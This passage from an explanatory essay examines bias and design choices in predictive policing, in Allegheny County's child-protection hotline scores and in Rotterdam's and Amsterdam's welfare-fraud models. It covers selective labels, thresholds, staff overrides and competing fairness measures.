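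The main objection to Lum and Isaac's study was that PredPol left out arrests and drug offenses, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported. The law professor Andrew Ferguson called the study hypothetical for this reason and because Oakland did not use the software, though the city had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol before its police canceled the plan. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Lum and Isaac answered that they had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with the health survey, and that burglary has no such source.

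Later evidence weakened the objection. The Markup found four agencies that had used the software for drug crime, and Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the software could predict drug crime.

Critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home, where the survey-based estimate places them. HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. It adds that the 20% simulation doesn't depend on the estimate.

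Lum and Isaac argue that their conclusion applies to every kind of police record, since victims' reports are uneven too. The warning is sound, but the Oakland study gives no reason to expect a 200-fold gap in burglary reports, and the records may even undercount burglary. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham argues that the effect of an officer's prejudice depends on whether the officer is dealing with a victim or a suspect. An officer who takes a Black burglary victim less seriously may record a lesser offense or discourage a report, which makes the area look safer and leads to fewer patrols. Prejudice against suspects adds records and brings more patrols. The same neighborhood could therefore get too much drug enforcement and too little protection from burglars.

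### The Los Angeles arrest study

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for racial effects in a field trial of PredPol's software. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, according to the published version. On each test day in three Los Angeles police divisions, officers received a map of 20 boxes from either the software or a crime analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which. The comparison covers 124 days in Foothill, 152 in North Hollywood and 234 in Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013.

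The researchers found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between software days and analyst days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions did not rise on software days. Inside the boxes they roughly doubled, which the researchers explain by the software's success in choosing places with more crime. Arrests per crime support this explanation:

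| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes in analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes in software boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This is useful evidence that the software did not immediately make arrests more racially skewed than an analyst's map did, but it cannot show that either map was fair. If both maps sent officers to overpoliced neighborhoods, the racial mix of arrests would be the same whichever map officers used that day. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the arrests were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches, and arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's 1.5 million contacts with the public each year.

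The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The trial lasted eight months or less in each division, and crimes recorded on software days and analyst days went into the same database, so any distortion would have affected later forecasts for both. The software also worked mostly from victims' reports. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a force uses arrests or discretionary offenses instead. Arrests doubled inside the boxes, so if the software had been trained on arrests, many of the new arrests in its data would have come from the places it had just selected.

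Isaac objects that the study combined all types of arrest, although the software targeted three property crimes. In Foothill, about 41% of arrests between 2010 and 2017 were for offenses such as loitering and drug possession. Isaac also divided the arrests in the boxes by each group's population and found that the Black arrest rate tripled in Foothill on software days and rose by 122% in Southwest. But adjusting for population cannot change the percentage increase, because a division's population is the same on software days and comparison days, and arrests in the boxes roughly doubled overall. The figures show that police arrested more Black people inside the boxes on software days, but not clearly that the racial mix changed. Isaac argues more convincingly that failing to find a difference does not prove there was none.

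### Repairing the records

The easiest remedy is to record whether officials opened each case because of a tip, a themed check, a random draw or a score. For a score, the record should include the version of the model that produced it. Without this information, developers cannot tell whether patterns in the data reflect the people investigated or the way they were selected. Police likewise need to record whether a victim reported each crime or an officer found it, and whether the officer was there because of a forecast.

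Reweighting can then correct for groups that officials checked too often or too rarely, but it would not change the estimate for the southern recipients in the earlier example. The city investigated 100 of the 1,000, so each investigated person would stand for 10. The 60 violations would become 600, and the estimated risk would still be 60%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* states the conditions for recovering the true rates. Among people with the same recorded facts, selection must not depend on the outcome, and everyone must have had some chance of selection. Choosing people because of tips breaks the first condition.

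A random sample fixes this. Suppose the city randomly picks 90 of the 900 southerners it has not investigated, investigates them and finds 14 violations. Each person in the sample represents 10 people, so the city estimates 140 violations among the 900. The 100 people investigated after tips represent only themselves and add 60 violations. The total is 200 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 20%. The city can do this calculation only if it has recorded which cases came from tips and which from the random sample.

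A random sample of 400 cases is enough to estimate a violation rate of 21% with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But if 7% of recipients are under 27, as in Rotterdam, only about 28 of the 400 would be that young. A city that wants to rely on age should sample extra young people and give each a smaller weight.

Random checks subject people to scrutiny without any suspicion. In Rotterdam, about four in five of those checked would have done nothing wrong. A city could limit the burden by checking documents instead of visiting homes, though it would probably miss some violations that a visit would reveal. Police could send a few patrols each shift to randomly chosen cells outside the forecast, which would give every cell a known chance of a visit.

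In child protection, investigating families at random is much harder to defend. A county could randomly select only from reports on which experienced screeners disagree, where either decision is reasonable. It would gain labels for the cases in which a score is most likely to change the decision, but it would still learn nothing about the reports that every screener dismisses.

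## Setting thresholds and deciding how staff use the score

A score affects nobody until officials decide what to do with it. Their rule is part of the objective, because it determines how many needless investigations they will accept to find one more real case. Let p be the probability that a case is real, C the harm of a needless investigation, and M the harm that investigating a real case would prevent. Investigating does more good than harm when:

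p × M > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + M)

A city that sets its threshold at 50% treats a missed case and a needless investigation as equally bad. If it sets the threshold at 10%, it treats a missed case as nine times as bad. A city may choose its threshold only to match the number of investigators it employs, but the choice still implies such a ratio.

### Allegheny's bands and defaults

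Version 2 of Allegheny County's hotline tool scores children from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the historical records, ranked by their predicted probability of placement. A score of 20 therefore puts a child in the top 5%, but courts later remove fewer than half of the children with this score, according to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by Gerchick and colleagues. The ranking is based on reports from 2010 to 2014, so more than 5% of children can score 20 if families now have longer records than families did then.

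Allegheny County published these rules for using the scores in April 2019:

| Group | Condition | What happens | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score above 17, and at least one child aged 16 or under | Staff investigate unless a supervisor overrides the default and explains why in writing | 24% |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score below 11, and every child aged 12 or over | The tool recommends closing the report | 4% |
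| All others | Neither of the above | Staff decide, with the score shown on a scale from green to red | 72% |

Under either protocol, the screener sees a label instead of a number. The developers call these defaults "nudges", and six times as many reports default to investigation as to closure. The low-risk label applies only if every child qualifies. The high-risk label applies if at least one child has a high score and any child in the family, not necessarily the same one, meets the age condition. For example, a 17-year-old who scores 19 and a toddler who scores 2 together put their family under the high-risk protocol.

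The law leaves general reports to the county's discretion, so the county sets these defaults and can adjust them without changing the model. According to the ACLU, the county later extended the low-risk protocol to families in which every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. A report on a family whose only child is nine and scored 12 would previously have been left to the screener's judgment, but the screener now gets a recommendation to close it.

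### The highest score in the family

Version 2 still gave each family the highest score of any child in the report, which raises the scores of larger families. Three of the 20 bands are above 17, so a randomly chosen child has a 15% chance of scoring above 17. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children scored above 17 would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ. Half the bands are below 11, so the chance that all n children scored below 11 would be 0.5ⁿ under the same assumption.

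| Children in the report | At least one scores above 17 | All score below 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% |
| 3 | 39% | 13% |
| 5 | 56% | 3% |

Siblings share parents and much of their recorded history, so their scores are not independent, and the real effect is smaller than this. If siblings always had identical scores, family size would make no difference. The effect still appears substantial, because by the county's own figures 24% of reports fell under the high-risk protocol, compared with 15% of children above the cutoff.

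The rule is reasonable in that an investigator who visits a home checks on every child in it, and the chance that a court will remove at least one child rises with the number of children. If two siblings each had an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one removal would be 19%. But a family's score doesn't mean the same thing as a single child's score. If children's scores were independent, 14% of three-child families would receive a 20, so a screener who took a 20 to mean the top 5% of families would be mistaken.

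Gerchick and colleagues call families scored this way "risky by association". They imagine three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18, in a report that names only the youngest as the alleged victim. The family comes under the high-risk protocol because of the 15-year-old's score. The county could have shown the screener all three scores, or only the alleged victim's. Its staff must assess every child in a report, and it considers the choice of whom to list as the victim somewhat arbitrary, which gave it some reason not to rely on the alleged victim's score but did not rule out showing all three.

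The auditors tested the effects of the household rules on the county's records from 2010 to 2014. Black and non-Black children were about equally likely to receive most individual scores, except 1 and 20. Under the household rules, 33% of Black households were classified as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so household size does not explain the gap. Among reports that listed at least five people, 47.4% of those involving Black households were recommended for investigation, compared with 30% of those involving other households.

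Some of the model's inputs add to this by recording whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A larger household is more likely to include such a person, and parents cannot remove the mark. When the auditors retrained the model without these "ever in" inputs, the area under the curve fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and the racial gap among the largest reports narrowed from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The inputs therefore added almost nothing to the model's predictive accuracy and explained little of the gap.

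The developers mostly reported accuracy per child, although screeners see one result per household. When the auditors measured the tool the way the county uses it, they found a lower area under the curve, more false positives and wider racial differences in some versions of the test.

The county had not replied to the auditors' two requests for comment when they published, but its general defense predates the audit. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) agreed with two outside ethicists that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Its *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* also contrasts the perceived effects of such tools with their actual ones. Neither point answers the criticism of the maximum rule. The model predicts each child's placement equally well whether the screener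 sees one score or three, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either display.

### Rotterdam's top tenth

Rotterdam re-ranked its welfare recipients and referred the highest-scoring tenth. With 30,000 recipients, this cutoff flags 3,000 people, however many recipients have broken the rules. If 21% have a violation, as in the city's random sample, there are 6,300 violators, and even a perfect model leaves 3,300 of them unflagged. If the city simplifies its forms and the rate falls to 5%, there are 1,500 violators, but the cutoff still flags 3,000 people, at least half of whom have no violation.

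Investigating a fixed share of cases, starting with the highest scores, makes the workload predictable and still works if every score is too high. Investigating every case above a fixed score lets the number of investigations fall when violations become rarer, but only if the score is a reliable probability.

### What 0.56 meant in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check model sent a welfare application for further investigation if it scored above a fixed threshold of 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A score of 0.56 does not necessarily mean a 56% chance that the application deserved investigation, because more than half of the training cases had the "investigation-worthy" label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people under the old process.

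A score can be adjusted for a new base rate by converting probabilities to odds, which are p / (1 − p):

real odds = odds from the score × (real base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

With a training base rate of 50% and a real one of 7%, this gives:

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ÷ (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of 0.096 / 1.096, or about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 for a true 56% chance.

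This result depends on several assumptions:

- *The score was accurate on the training data.* Among training cases with a score of 0.56, 56% had the label.
- *Exactly half of the training cases were positive.* The true share was higher, which lowers the answer. With 60%, a score of 0.56 would mean a 6% chance.
- *Seven percent of new applications deserved investigation.* This is the rate at which caseworkers flagged people, and nobody measured the true rate. If it were 14%, the answer would be about 17%.
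- *Only the base rate differed.* Investigation-worthy applications had the same mix of recorded facts in both groups, and so did the others.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. The training data came from past investigations, so even the applications without the label had usually looked suspicious to someone. Ordinary applications may look quite different, so the true probability at 0.56 could be higher or lower than 9%.

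The adjustment also changes the trade-off implied by the threshold. If 56% were the true probability, the city would be treating a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed case, but at 9% it would be treating a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. A city that wanted to investigate fewer people could therefore have adopted a rule that led it to investigate more, and investigations did mostly increase in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy. A higher threshold would have reduced flags without changing the target.

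### Whether staff notice a wrong score

Allegheny and Amsterdam both leave the final decision to people, who may be able to correct a poor score. A software fault in Version 1 of Allegheny's tool let researchers test whether they do. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the two sets of scores with staff decisions in 27,575 records, each for one child in one report.

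At the time, a placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" label, which a supervisor could override. Staff investigated 66% of the cases with this label, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The screeners' concern was usually justified, since investigators then opened more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

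De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still look up the original records, which were correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff may lack that experience. The study is good evidence that staff can notice faulty inputs, but it does not test whether they can correct for a poor target, because it measured mistakes against the score the model should have produced.

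### Overrides and the racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if the county had let Version 1 decide alone, investigating every child who scored 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison with a corrected dataset supplied by the county.

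| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff with the score: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap with the score alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Gap with staff | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

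The main finding still held, since staff decisions had less than half the racial gap of the score alone. The accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion from it. They had counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Staff said they were not trying to predict either event.

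The researchers observed or interviewed 13 hotline workers. When these workers departed from the score, it was mostly because they knew something it did not reflect. One caseworker wanted to screen out a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Another planned to override a low-risk label because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's mental health medication and an earlier report contained a similar allegation. Some workers also discounted scores that they thought were high only because a family had used public services. Discounting these scores could produce racial balance even if workers were not aiming for it, because Black families in the county have more recorded contact with those services.

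Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to work without supervision. Two of the three helped develop the tool. They compared reports from before and after its launch and found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points, from about 11. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, which usually default to investigation. In the corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues used, which cover a shorter period, the gap fell only from 7.8 points to 7.1.

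These findings are compatible. The score alone would have widened the gap, so overrides helped prevent that, but the default may also have led staff to treat high-scoring families more alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch, investigations of children who qualified for the mandatory label rose for both races, and slightly more for white children. A city that credited only its staff or only its software for the result could remove the part that was helping.

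### What caseworkers say about a score

Researchers recorded caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports. Randomly selected teams could see a placement score from 1 to 20, which they were supposed to open only after an initial discussion. Wildeman and co-authors found that caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with them and ignored those in the middle. One called such scores "useless", and another said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."

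The screen also showed the predicted chance of placement for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the score. Children with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. A team could have agreed to investigate above a certain probability, but the researchers never saw one do so.

When a score surprised caseworkers, they usually explained it away. They pointed to the tool's emphasis on a family's past and to information it lacked, such as a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped drinking. Some of these explanations were wrong. For instance, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. The score changed the decision in only two cases, both times toward taking a closer look. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, though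 a study this small could miss a modest one.

*Better Together?* describes a larger trial of a similar tool, with 4,681 participants, in which the score did change whom workers investigated, though not simply by leading them to investigate more high-scoring children. Workers' notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on what had changed instead of searching through a family's history. The researchers estimate that workers with the score and full discretion would do better than either the score alone or a rule requiring investigation above a cutoff. They could not test this directly because the trial could not legally include a group in which the score determined who was investigated.

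### When discretion can repair a bad target

Staff can compensate for a poor target when they have relevant information that the model lacks. A placement score estimates the risk that a court will remove a child, while a caseworker can consider whether a visit would help. Workers in the trial seem to have done this, which would correct for ranking families by risk instead of benefit. Staff also need the time and authority to act on what they know. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a two-year study of a child welfare agency, Saxena and Guha (2023) found that caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" when algorithms disrupted their decisions, but got no extra time or resources for it.

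Giving staff discretion over the score does not help when they share the mistake in the labels. Amsterdam trained its model on caseworkers' ideas of a suspicious application, so a caseworker who checks its flags is likely to find them convincing. A hotline worker who mistakes poverty for neglect will likewise agree with a score that reflects the same mistake. Experience may not correct either worker's judgment. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or screened out.

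Staff also cannot correct cases they never see. Every report to Allegheny's hotline reaches a screener, who can send it for investigation even if the child's score is low. Rotterdam's officials had no reason to open the files of the nine-tenths of recipients below the cutoff, so they could only use their discretion to spare people the model had flagged. The effort required to override a score matters too. A supervisor in Allegheny must write a justification to close a high-risk report but not to investigate one, which makes investigation the easier choice when the evidence is unclear.

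A city can learn more from overrides if it records why staff made each one, whether the score was high or low. Staff doubts of this kind helped persuade Allegheny to stop predicting re-referral. Frequent overrides for the same reason suggest a fault in the rule or the model that the city should correct. For example, if supervisors keep closing reports about children already in custody, the county can exempt those children from the default instead of relying on someone to notice each case.

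## Adding a fairness requirement

A city can try to reduce bias by giving its model a second objective, such as wrongly flagging equal shares of migrants and non-migrants. Officials can misspecify this objective too. They want fair treatment but can only compare counts, most of which depend on the same labels as the original target. Amsterdam tested its Smart Check welfare model for bias before using it, corrected the bias it found, and then ran a pilot in which the bias reversed.

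### Four measures of one model

Lighthouse Reports published results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants from the city's first version of the model. They imply these counts for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
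| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

City staff decided which applications were worth investigating, so "wrongly flagged" here means that they disagreed with the model. At least four measures of fairness can come from such a table:

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 346 of 1,000, or 34.6% | 530 of 1,000, or 53.0% |
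| False discovery rate | How many of its flags are wrong? | 137 of 346, or 39.6% | 177 of 530, or 33.3% |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 137 of 1,000, or 13.7% | 177 of 1,000, or 17.7% |
| False positive rate | How many people with sound applications does it flag? | 137 of 530, or 25.9% | 177 of 403, or 43.9% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the false discovery rate, which makes it look harsher on Dutch applicants because its flags on them were more often mistaken. An applicant who filled in the form correctly has most reason to care about the false positive rate. Someone the city has already called in can use the false discovery rate to see how often such a summons is a mistake.

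### What a model cannot equalize

These measures are arithmetically related. For one group, let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and p the precision, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate.

1. The model correctly flags a share b × t of the group.
2. Correct flags are a share p of all flags, so wrong flags make up b × t × (1 − p)/p of the group. This is the false positive share.
3. People with sound applications make up 1 − b of the group. Dividing the wrong flags by this share gives the false positive rate:

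false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p × t

In Amsterdam's figures, 47.0% of Dutch and 59.7% of non-Dutch applications were worth investigating. The model found 44.4% of the Dutch cases and 59.2% of the non-Dutch ones. The formula then gives:

- Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 = 0.26
- Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 = 0.44

Both match the published rates, as they had to, because the base rates come from the same figures. The match therefore checks the algebra but not the city's data.

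If two groups have different base rates, b/(1 − b) differs between them. A model then cannot have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate for both groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never finds a real case. If it flags anyone wrongly, it also cannot have both the same false positive share and the same false positive rate for the two groups, because the share equals the rate multiplied by 1 − b.

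If the model instead flagged 40% of each group and 35% of its flags were wrong in both, the false positive share would be 14% in each group. Those three measures would be equal, but the fourth, the false positive rate, would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another. The theorem rules out perfect equality on certain measures together, but groups that are far apart can still move closer on all of them. Suppose better data allowed the model to flag 40% of Dutch applicants, with 36% of those flags wrong, and nothing changed for anyone else. All four gaps would shrink:

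| Gap between the groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 13.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.7 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 3.3 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 16.7 points |

The difference matters to a designer, who might otherwise stop looking for better data in the belief that every gain brings an equal loss.

### Amsterdam's choice

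Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear such investigations in proportion to its size. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate. A city can calculate the share by checking only the people the model flags, as long as it knows the size of each group. Weerts (2026) points out in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that the rate also depends on how many unflagged applications were sound, which a city cannot tell from selective labels.

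The drawback is that a group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer sound applications, so equal false positive shares make each of them more likely to be wrongly flagged. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, a sound application from a non-Dutch applicant would be 31% more likely to be wrongly flagged than one from a Dutch applicant.

Another City of Amsterdam team, which built a model to prioritize reports of illegal holiday rentals, chose the false positive rate because it wanted people who had broken no rule to face the same chance of an investigation. It accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Smart Check would have failed that standard even with equal false positive shares, because its ratio of false positive rates would have been 1.31. But the 0.8 limit comes from American employment guidelines, and Weerts points out that it does not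 apply in the Netherlands. The rental team also had better information. It generally trusted its labels, and inspectors were in principle going to investigate every reported address eventually.

Smart Check's labels were more doubtful, because they depended on subjective staff judgments. If staff were too ready to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some wrong flags would have been recorded as correct. If, for example, 40 of the 354 flags recorded as correct per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were wrong, the real false positive share would be 21.7% instead of 17.7%. A model that equalized the recorded shares would then still wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often.

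The decision tree in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) offers the false positive share only to designers who trust their labels. It directs everyone else to counterfactual fairness, which compares a decision with the one the same person would have received as a member of a different group. This would have been hard for Smart Check's designers to apply, because it requires assumptions about how nationality affects a person's other circumstances. According to the handbook, people rarely agree on such assumptions.

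### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

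Amsterdam corrected the model only for nationality. It changed how much each past case counted in training:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | Counts for more | Counts for less |
| Not investigation-worthy | Counts for less | Counts for more |

The standard version of this technique weights each combination of nationality and label by its expected share of cases if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In an invented training set with two groups of equal size, 47% of the first group and 60% of the second are investigation-worthy, for an overall rate of 53.5%. Each investigation-worthy case gets a weight of 53.5/47, or 1.14, in the first group and 53.5/60, or 0.89, in the second. Weighting the other cases by the same rule gives both groups a weighted rate of 53.5%. Inputs that are useful only as clues to a person's nationality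 then help the model less in predicting the label.

Reweighting uses nationality only during training, so the finished model does not need it as an input. The city could instead have set a higher threshold for non-Western applicants, but that would have required using nationality in each decision. Weerts notes that using a protected characteristic as an explicit criterion can amount to direct discrimination.

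In tests, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted. Internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the bias against men remained, and the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The false positive rate had already been higher for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city said its own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

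A model can reach equal shares by wrongly flagging fewer non-Western applicants or more Western ones. Only the first reduces the harm that worried the city, but both improve the measure equally. Weerts argues more generally in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that developers can satisfy a numerical constraint in countless ways, many of which do not serve its purpose.

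Nationality was also an imperfect proxy for the group the city wanted to protect. A Dutch citizen with migrant parents and no second passport counts as Dutch, so reweighting by nationality does not directly help that person.

### The live pilot

Sources give three date ranges for the 2023 pilot: April to July, June to August, and, on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, April to August. The Pulitzer Center describes a launch with a limited set of applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model checked all incoming ones from June, so the city may have started with only some applications in April and expanded the pilot later.

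During the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The first version had been biased the other way in both cases. Investigations mostly increased, although the city had wanted fewer. They were barely more or less likely to find something than investigations under the caseworkers' process.

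The city's research platform has a more favorable account, in which the final evaluation, at the end of 2023, found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they worked from detailed pilot results and published their data. The platform's account has no figures, and the date it lists for presenting the evaluation to the council, February 2023, is before the pilot began.

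Both accounts leave it unclear how the model compared with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with their earlier work on other applications. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, at least at the start. If so, the city could have compared the two on the same applications.

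### Why the bias may have reversed

Chance is one possible explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the gap would be only 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but the gap would be too large to dismiss as chance. This uncertainty may be why the city called its bias analysis inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

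The reweighting may also have overcorrected. The city chose its weights to offset a pattern in past investigations, and if that pattern was weaker among new applicants, the same weights would have favored non-Dutch applicants too much. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, but a far larger share of the training cases were worth investigating, so the two groups clearly differed.

A lower base rate alone would not explain the reversal. If the test had equalized false positive shares at base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rate would have been 31% higher for non-Dutch applicants. If those false positive rates had stayed the same in the pilot while the base rate fell to 7% in both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 31% more often, which is the opposite of what happened. The low threshold explains the increase in investigations better than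 it explains the change in who was wrongly flagged.

Staff judgments could also be partly responsible. If investigators confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch applicants too readily, fewer flags on those applicants would have counted as wrong, and Dutch applicants would have seemed to fare worse. This bias would also fit the caseworkers' results. But human reviewers also judged the first test, in which non-Dutch applicants fared worse, so biased judgments cannot be the whole explanation unless the reviewers or their standards changed.

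The data cannot separate these causes. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' code and returned totals. The totals covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood separately, so they could not show how the model treated combined groups such as migrant women. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to similar conclusions. The journalists found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

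### Whether another rule would have worked

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. More cases would have shown whether the new gaps were real, but the city would still have had to decide which gaps mattered most. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, thought questions such as "What is bias?" were political. Many of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed faced the same difficulty, and several said that developers should not have to decide which differences are acceptable. Some of their organizations describe the possible harm in everyday language before choosing a fairness measure, which makes it easier for councilors and welfare recipients to take part in the choice.

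Equalizing the share flagged would have avoided relying on doubtful labels, because it depends only on whom the model selects. It also fits Dutch law fairly well. Weerts explains that selecting someone for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, so a gap such as 53% against 35% needs an objective justification. But if non-Dutch applicants really did submit more incorrect applications, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, equal selection would mean missing more of their errors or investigating more Dutch applicants whose applications were correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an investigation leads to. Applicants are worse off if the city misses an error it would have corrected before a debt built up, but better off if it misses one it would have penalized.

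Hans de Zwart, the digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that any such rule could work. In a letter to officials, he argued that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, and that one corrected for migrant women could still be unfair to migrant women in certain postal codes. Small group sizes support his doubt. Five yes-or-no traits divide people into 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would give each group an average of only 50. With so few applications per group, a city could not measure most gaps between groups, let alone correct them.

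His argument applies to caseworkers too, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out. When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, which had opposed Smart Check, agreed that the old process discriminated but did not see this as a reason to automate it.

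As in Rotterdam, removing individual inputs does little if the target itself is linked to a protected characteristic. Weerts argues that when nobody can justify the resulting difference between groups, the only algorithmic alternative is a new model with a target less closely tied to that characteristic. For Smart Check, that would have meant replacing the "investigation-worthy" label before choosing a fairness measure.

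## Checking the score against independent evidence

Amsterdam measured its model's bias against the judgments of its own staff, so its results were only as sound as those judgments. Ordinary accuracy tests have the same weakness. *External validation* avoids it by checking a score against outcomes that the agency using the score does not produce, such as injuries treated in a hospital.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A county scores 1,000 children. Courts later remove 100 of them from home, and 100 suffer serious harm, but only 40 children are in both groups. A model that predicts placement perfectly flags the 100 children who are later removed, so its area under the curve (AUC) for placement, the county's usual test, is 1. But it flags only 40 of the 100 harmed children, along with 60 of the other 900, so its AUC for serious harm is 0.67.

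### Allegheny's corrected accuracy figures

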